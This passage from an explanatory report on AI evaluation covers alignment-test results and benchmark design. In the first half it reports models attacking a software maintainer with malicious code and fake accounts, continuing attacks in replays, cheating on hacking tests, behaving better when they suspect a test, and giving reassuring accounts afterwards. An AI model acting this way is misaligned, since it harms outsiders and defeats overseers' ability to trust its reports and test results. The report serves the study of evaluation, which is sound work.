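| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
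| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Mythos 5's attack was evidently not a fluke, since the model tried something similar in most runs. Six of the eight models did so at least once. Opus 4.8's rate is probably an underestimate, because the model ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs.

The last two models have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because it considered an attack wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it saw no workable way to carry one out. GPT-5.5's clean record therefore partly reflects its limited ability. It might attack if the obstacles were smaller, and a more capable successor might get past them. OpenAI's next two models in the table attacked more often.

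Results from the suite also failed to predict behavior in the replay of the original incident. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1% of runs on the 100 scenarios, yet all three frequently continued the attack in the replay. The two measures differ because the replay counted preparations. The replay also began with an attack under way, so the model had to abandon a plan instead of not starting one. Even the models that stopped usually did not undo what had already been done to the maintainer.

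Those differences probably explain much of the discrepancy, but they don't make the low scores more reassuring. An agent on a long job often has to continue from a summary of earlier work, and sometimes that work was a mistake. Anyone who had seen only GPT-5.5's 500 clean runs would reasonably have expected it to stop.

### Better conduct or better recognition?

Mythos 5 attempted delivery in 60% of runs, while Anthropic's later models did so in 1% or less. The drop could mean that alignment training had started to generalize. Opus 5 was already taking the ARC-AGI-3 test in July, so Anthropic can't have trained it on scenarios that the institute wrote after the incident. Anthropic had also examined similar incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. It found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning but found that such reasoning had become less common across its released models over time,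 and it tentatively attributes this to changes in its training environments.

The institute isn't convinced that training explains the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as the main disagreement between the two organizations, though both agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. The improvement might instead come from evaluation awareness, meaning that the later models behaved better because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs on the 100 scenarios, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

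Suppose, for example, a model has 300 clean runs but suspects an alignment test in 240 of them. If the suspicion could account for its good behavior in those runs, only the other 60 are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The ceiling on its rate of misconduct then rises from 3/300, or 1%, to 3/60, or 5%.

Even the 60 remaining runs may not be reliable evidence, because a model may recognize a test without writing that down. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test on its own in 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the true rate of recognition could be anywhere between the two figures.

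A test can also make a model look worse than it is if the model treats the environment as simulated, because it may then do things it would avoid if real people were involved. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's output correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate is therefore hard to interpret, although the attacks still went beyond its instructions. Such statements appeared in 24% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and in fewer than 10% of each other model's runs.

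Misconduct can be relevant to safety even when the model says that nothing is real, because models sometimes mistake real situations for simulated ones. Mythos 5 said that nothing was real in a case involving a real maintainer, and OpenAI found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from actual work.

Better training and better recognition of tests could each produce a low score, so more scenarios of the same sort wouldn't separate them. The OpenAI and Apollo experiment used a better approach because it changed what a model believed about being tested and measured whether its behavior changed too.

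### Cheating rates

Cheating on a task is a more ordinary form of misconduct than attacking strangers, and its measured rate depends on what testers count and what they catch. In a July 2026 study of its hacking tests, UK AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or broke an explicit rule. Another model checked each run for violations and could miss some, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated. When asked about it afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Those answers were at least a warning sign, whereas Mythos 5's answers about the maintainer had been reassuring.

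An overall cheating rate also doesn't show where the cheating happens. Suppose a suite has 20 scenarios with the same number of runs each. A model could get a rate of 1% by cheating in 20% of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 19, or by cheating in 1% of its runs on every scenario. The difference would matter a great deal to a customer whose work resembled the one bad scenario.

### From test results to a judgment of risk

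Even an accurate measure of how often a model misbehaves isn't enough to tell how dangerous it is, because the danger also depends on how much damage each failure does. In April 2026 Anthropic described an earlier version of Claude Mythos as both its best-aligned model so far and probably its greatest alignment-related risk. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* explains how both can be true with Anthropic's comparison to mountain guides, whose skill leads people to hire them for more dangerous climbs. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but each failure does three times as much damage because people trust it with bigger jobs, the expected damage rises by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5).

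Anthropic has to combine both kinds of evidence in its risk reports, which the independent evaluator METR reviews. METR's March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, and suggested more analysis in some places. METR's October review was much harsher. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

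METR's best guess was nevertheless that the risk was low, based mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That is a reasonable basis for judging July's models, since limits on ability are easier to test than conduct. It will be less useful if later models become more capable, and Anthropic would then need much stronger evidence about how they behave.

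## How to build an evaluation that can support a claim of generality

The tasks that an evaluator hides from developers limit what the results can show. The 2014 video game contest hid ten arcade games, so a good result was evidence about other games of that kind but not about booking a flight. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) propose that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the hidden tasks should differ from the ones its developers could practice on.

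### Hiding items, tasks or whole domains

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed 17 benchmarks for AI agents, meaning programs that use a language model to do things like browse websites or write software. They sorted the benchmarks by how general a claim each one seemed to support, and checked whether the designers had held out the right material:

| Claim | Example | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did so |
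|---|---|---|---|
| One task, fixed conditions | Grade-school math problems | New items of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task, changing conditions | Booking flights after a website changes its layout | Items from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in a domain | Doing whatever a user wants on the web | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Any domain | Browsing the web and controlling a robot | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

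Only five of the 17 benchmarks passed, even though designers got credit for just saying that they planned to add held-out material. Seven had no held-out material and no stated plan to add any. Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess which level of generality the designers had in mind.

WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, illustrates the risk. An agent called STeP led its ranking with a success rate of 35.8%, more than double the best result in the original WebArena paper. STeP's developers had written routines for particular tasks in the benchmark. To open a Reddit user's profile, for example, the agent added "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address. That routine would fail if Reddit changed its addresses and would not help on an unfamiliar site.

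Kapoor and colleagues did not run STeP on other websites, so their results don't show how much worse it would perform there, though it would be surprising if it performed just as well. They don't criticize its developers, who wanted an agent for tasks known in advance. But a company choosing a web agent could easily misread the ranking. Kapoor and colleagues want benchmark designers to rule out shortcuts, since that is much easier than inspecting every agent for them.

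### A procedure

The earlier cases suggest six steps:

1. State which tasks the claim covers, such as "turn-based puzzle games that most adults can learn in 20 minutes". Without such a limit, readers can take success on 57 Atari games as evidence about almost anything.
2. Sample from those tasks by a rule that ignores how any system performs. The original Atari researchers drew their test games at random from a list, while Google's exam of easy questions kept only questions that some model had failed.
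3. Hide whole kinds of task as well as individual items, because agents that had mastered CoinRun's ordinary levels still ran past the coin when researchers moved it.
4. Fix the harness and the permitted preparation before testing starts, since the choice of harness changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than 30 points.
5. Test each system once, or replace the tasks between tests, as the video game contest did.
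6. Report results for each kind of task, next to those of people and very simple programs, such as the color-following program in the Animal-AI Olympics.

Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, recommend similar reporting for game-playing programs. They also ask benchmark designers to describe what makes each problem difficult and to disclose any deliberate bias and known limits on how far the results generalize. They warn that researchers will overfit to even a well-designed benchmark if it becomes the only test of whether a method succeeds or a paper gets published.

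### What a perfect record on 55 games can show

Suppose that a system passes all 55 games in a hidden set, the size of each hidden set in ARC-AGI-3. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If it fails a share p of all the games in the population, its chance of passing 55 independent random draws is (1 − p)^55. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^55 = 0.05

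p = 1 − 0.05^(1/55) = 0.053, or about 5.3%

A system that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect record. One failure in 55 games would raise the bound to about 8.3%.

This calculation treats the games as independent. But the 55 games might be variations on ten kinds, so that a system able to play one game of a kind can play the others of that kind. The test then has only ten independent results, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), so a perfect record is compatible with failing about 26% of all kinds of game.

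Overlap is usually partial. A formula from survey statistics, which *GYROval* (2026) cites in discussing how to analyze tests of language models, covers the cases in between:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the average number of games of each kind, and ρ measures how closely results within a kind agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (completely). Dividing the number of games by the design effect gives the effective number. With 55 games of ten kinds, m is 5.5:

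| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of games | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.25 | 16.9 | about 16% |
| 1 | 5.5 | 10 | 26% |

The middle row is an approximation. Evaluators also can't estimate ρ from a perfect record, because results that never vary don't show which games systems tend to pass or fail together. They have to use systems that fail some of the games, and the estimate may depend on which systems they choose. For the usual learning algorithms, Atari's 57 games overlapped so heavily that scores on five of the games predicted the median score.

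### Why errors belong at the level of kinds

Overlap also matters when a system fails some of the tasks. Imagine a test with ten kinds of game and 100 levels of each, in which an agent wins every level of eight kinds and none of the other two. Its average is 80%. The standard error is the typical amount by which such an average would vary if the evaluator drew a new sample:

- Treating the 1,000 levels as independent: √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points
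- Treating the ten kinds as the sample: 0.42 / √10 = 0.133, or 13.3 percentage points

The 0.42 is the standard deviation of the ten results. The first calculation applies to new levels of the same ten games. A claim of generality is about new games, so it requires the second calculation, which gives an error ten times as large.

The difference can be large in real data too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that grouping related questions made some standard errors more than three times as large for Anthropic models on two popular benchmarks. The paper recommends publishing the number of groups alongside the number of questions.

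Even the corrected errors tend to be too small when there are few groups, and *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20 groups, a statistical test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time may do so 8% to 12% of the time. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore usually add new kinds of game before adding more levels.

### Tasks outside the sample

The 5.3% and the 26% apply only to tasks that the evaluator could have drawn. The ARC Prize Foundation's designers invented its 55 games and kept the ones that enough people could finish, rather than picking them at random from all possible puzzle games. At best, the bound covers other games that the same designers would have made and kept.

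A larger sample of the same kind of task doesn't support a claim about other kinds. A perfect record on a million ordinary CoinRun levels would be no evidence about levels where the coin is somewhere else. To extend a claim to other tasks, evaluators need a separate sample of those tasks or good evidence about why the system succeeds.

### When the same task counts twice

Redundant tasks can also change which system looks best. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give an example with three agents and three tasks, then add a fourth task that is a minor variant of the third:

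| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average of three | Variant of task 3 | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 84 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 88 |

The new task adds almost no information, but it reverses the ranking because C's best task now counts twice. Averaging the two versions of task 3 first, then averaging the three kinds of task, gives 86.2 for A, 84.8 for B and 83.8 for C, which restores the original order.

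That remedy requires someone to decide which tasks are of the same kind. Balduzzi and colleagues propose a method called Nash averaging, which uses only the scores. It is based on a hypothetical game in which one player chooses a mix of agents and the other chooses the mix of tasks that is hardest for those agents. Each task's weight is its share of the task mix when neither player can gain by changing their own mix. Exact copies of a task share the weight that a single copy would have had, so adding copies does not change the result.

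Balduzzi and colleagues applied this method to results for 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. The human baseline tied for first with the best agents. The researchers concluded that agents had seemed better than people because the suite had many games that suited agents and few that called on specifically human skills. The study predates Agent57, which beat the human baseline on every game.

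*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that Nash averaging can judge agents on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data. Because Nash averaging ignores copies of a task, it also leaves no way to give an important task more weight. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that users may have good reason to disagree with its weights. For a claim of generality, it seems better to announce the kinds of task and their weights in advance, and to use Nash averaging to check whether the ranking depends on redundant tasks.

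### Two proposals for certifying general intelligence

Two recent proposals would test for artificial general intelligence (AGI) across ten broad abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive skills. Its ten abilities, which include mathematics, working memory and visual processing, are based on a well-established theory of human intelligence, and each contributes up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, though both models are now well behind the best.

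In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) set out Google DeepMind's framework of ten abilities, including attention, learning and social cognition. They propose comparing each system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, but they have not yet scored any real systems this way.

The two proposals differ most in what they keep hidden:

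| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| List of abilities | Public | Public |
| Test material | Public task descriptions and sample questions, which graders can supplement | Private test sets, ideally |
| Defense against practice | Rephrased questions, or similar but different ones | Secrecy, and several task formats for each ability |
| Who checks the results | Anyone can grade a system and publish a score | An independent third party audits the tasks and the results |

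Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoid a fixed set of questions. A grader can write new ones on the day of the test, so there is no answer key to leak. Rephrasing a question keeps a model from relying on a memorized answer, but a developer still knows every kind of task in advance and can train a model on each. Scores may also differ between graders, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

The private tests in DeepMind's framework protect better against practice on particular tasks but do less to stop a company from training a model separately for each of the ten published abilities. Neither proposal could support a claim of full generality under Kapoor and colleagues' rule, because neither holds back a whole domain.

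Someone defending a claim about coverage could fairly reply that if the ten abilities really cover human thinking, there is no other domain to hold back. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, notes that Hendrycks and colleagues' approach measures breadth across domains and doesn't require transfer to new conditions. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point and say that researchers still need to establish how each ability relates to real-world performance. An evaluator could partly test transfer by adding unannounced tasks that combine several abilities in an unfamiliar setting.

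Both teams recommend publishing a profile of abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes averaging the ten scores because strength in one domain can hide a complete lack of ability in another. GPT-5's overall score of 57% included a zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a hypothetical system that scores 90% overall but zero on that ability to a brilliant person with amnesia.

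DeepMind's plan also depends on tests that nobody has built yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI*, which announced the framework, invited the public to design tests for five abilities in a Kaggle contest. The resulting tests would be useful for DeepMind's plan only if their designers kept them private afterwards.

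### The costs of secrecy

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a hidden task is ambiguous or graded incorrectly. When Kapoor and colleagues examined public agent evaluations, they found that the developers of STeP and another agent had counted some failed tasks as successes and left out a few tasks. Similar mistakes in a secret test might go unnoticed for years. An independent auditor can look for them, but the public then has to trust the auditor, and anyone who sees the tasks could leak them.

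Testing commercial models also exposes the tasks to their developers. As a precaution, the ARC Prize Foundation uses a separate set of games for its offline contest, which requires building twice as many hidden games.

Replacing tasks is expensive. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation set up its own game studio and brought people to a testing center in San Francisco three days a week. Running a leading model on the full test can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the Foundation stops a model on any level once it has used five times as many actions as the median person. The best scores rose from almost nothing to nearly 100% within about six months of launch, so a costly set of tasks may not stay useful for long.

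Publishing old tasks when new ones replace them allows some auditing. The video game contest did this by turning earlier hidden games into practice material. However, new tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones, as happened with a remake of ImageNet's test set. Evaluators can measure the difference by running a few older systems on both sets.

### What changes for alignment tests

An average is a poor summary of how safely a system behaves. A coding agent that behaves well in 99 kinds of job but deletes the customer's backups in the hundredth averages 99%. Evaluators should separately report the kinds of job where the system behaves worst and how much harm each failure could do. They should also report how often it refuses, since a model that refuses all work will rarely misbehave.

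The worst result in a large suite can still be due to chance. If a model misbehaves 1% of the time in every one of 100 scenarios, and the evaluator runs each scenario ten times, about ten scenarios will show at least one failure and so appear to have a failure rate of 10% or more. The evaluator should therefore rerun the worst scenarios before singling them out. Ten runs without a failure are also weak evidence that the model behaves well in a given scenario, since the upper bound on its failure rate there is still 26%.

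Random sampling may miss rare but serious failures, so evaluators also need to search for them, for instance by altering a scenario until the model misbehaves. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but measuring how often it would happen in normal use takes a separate sample of ordinary jobs. Developers should also reserve whole kinds of misconduct for testing and keep them out of alignment training, as in the OpenAI and Apollo Research experiment, where the tests were very unlike the training scenarios.

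Burnell and colleagues consider it essential to test a system on the work it will do before deployment. For an agent, that means giving it the same tools, permissions and supervision it will have in use, and starting some jobs partway through, as in the replay of Mythos 5's attack. Kapoor and colleagues point out that tests of agents usually leave people out, although a real user may have to approve an email before the agent sends it. Leaving out that approval could make an agent look more dangerous than it is, and testing it with an unusually careful supervisor could make it look safer than it is.

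Realistic tests also make models less likely to notice that they are being evaluated, but they can put outsiders at risk, as happened with Mythos 5's attack. Simulated tests avoid that risk, but some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, usually notice the simulation.
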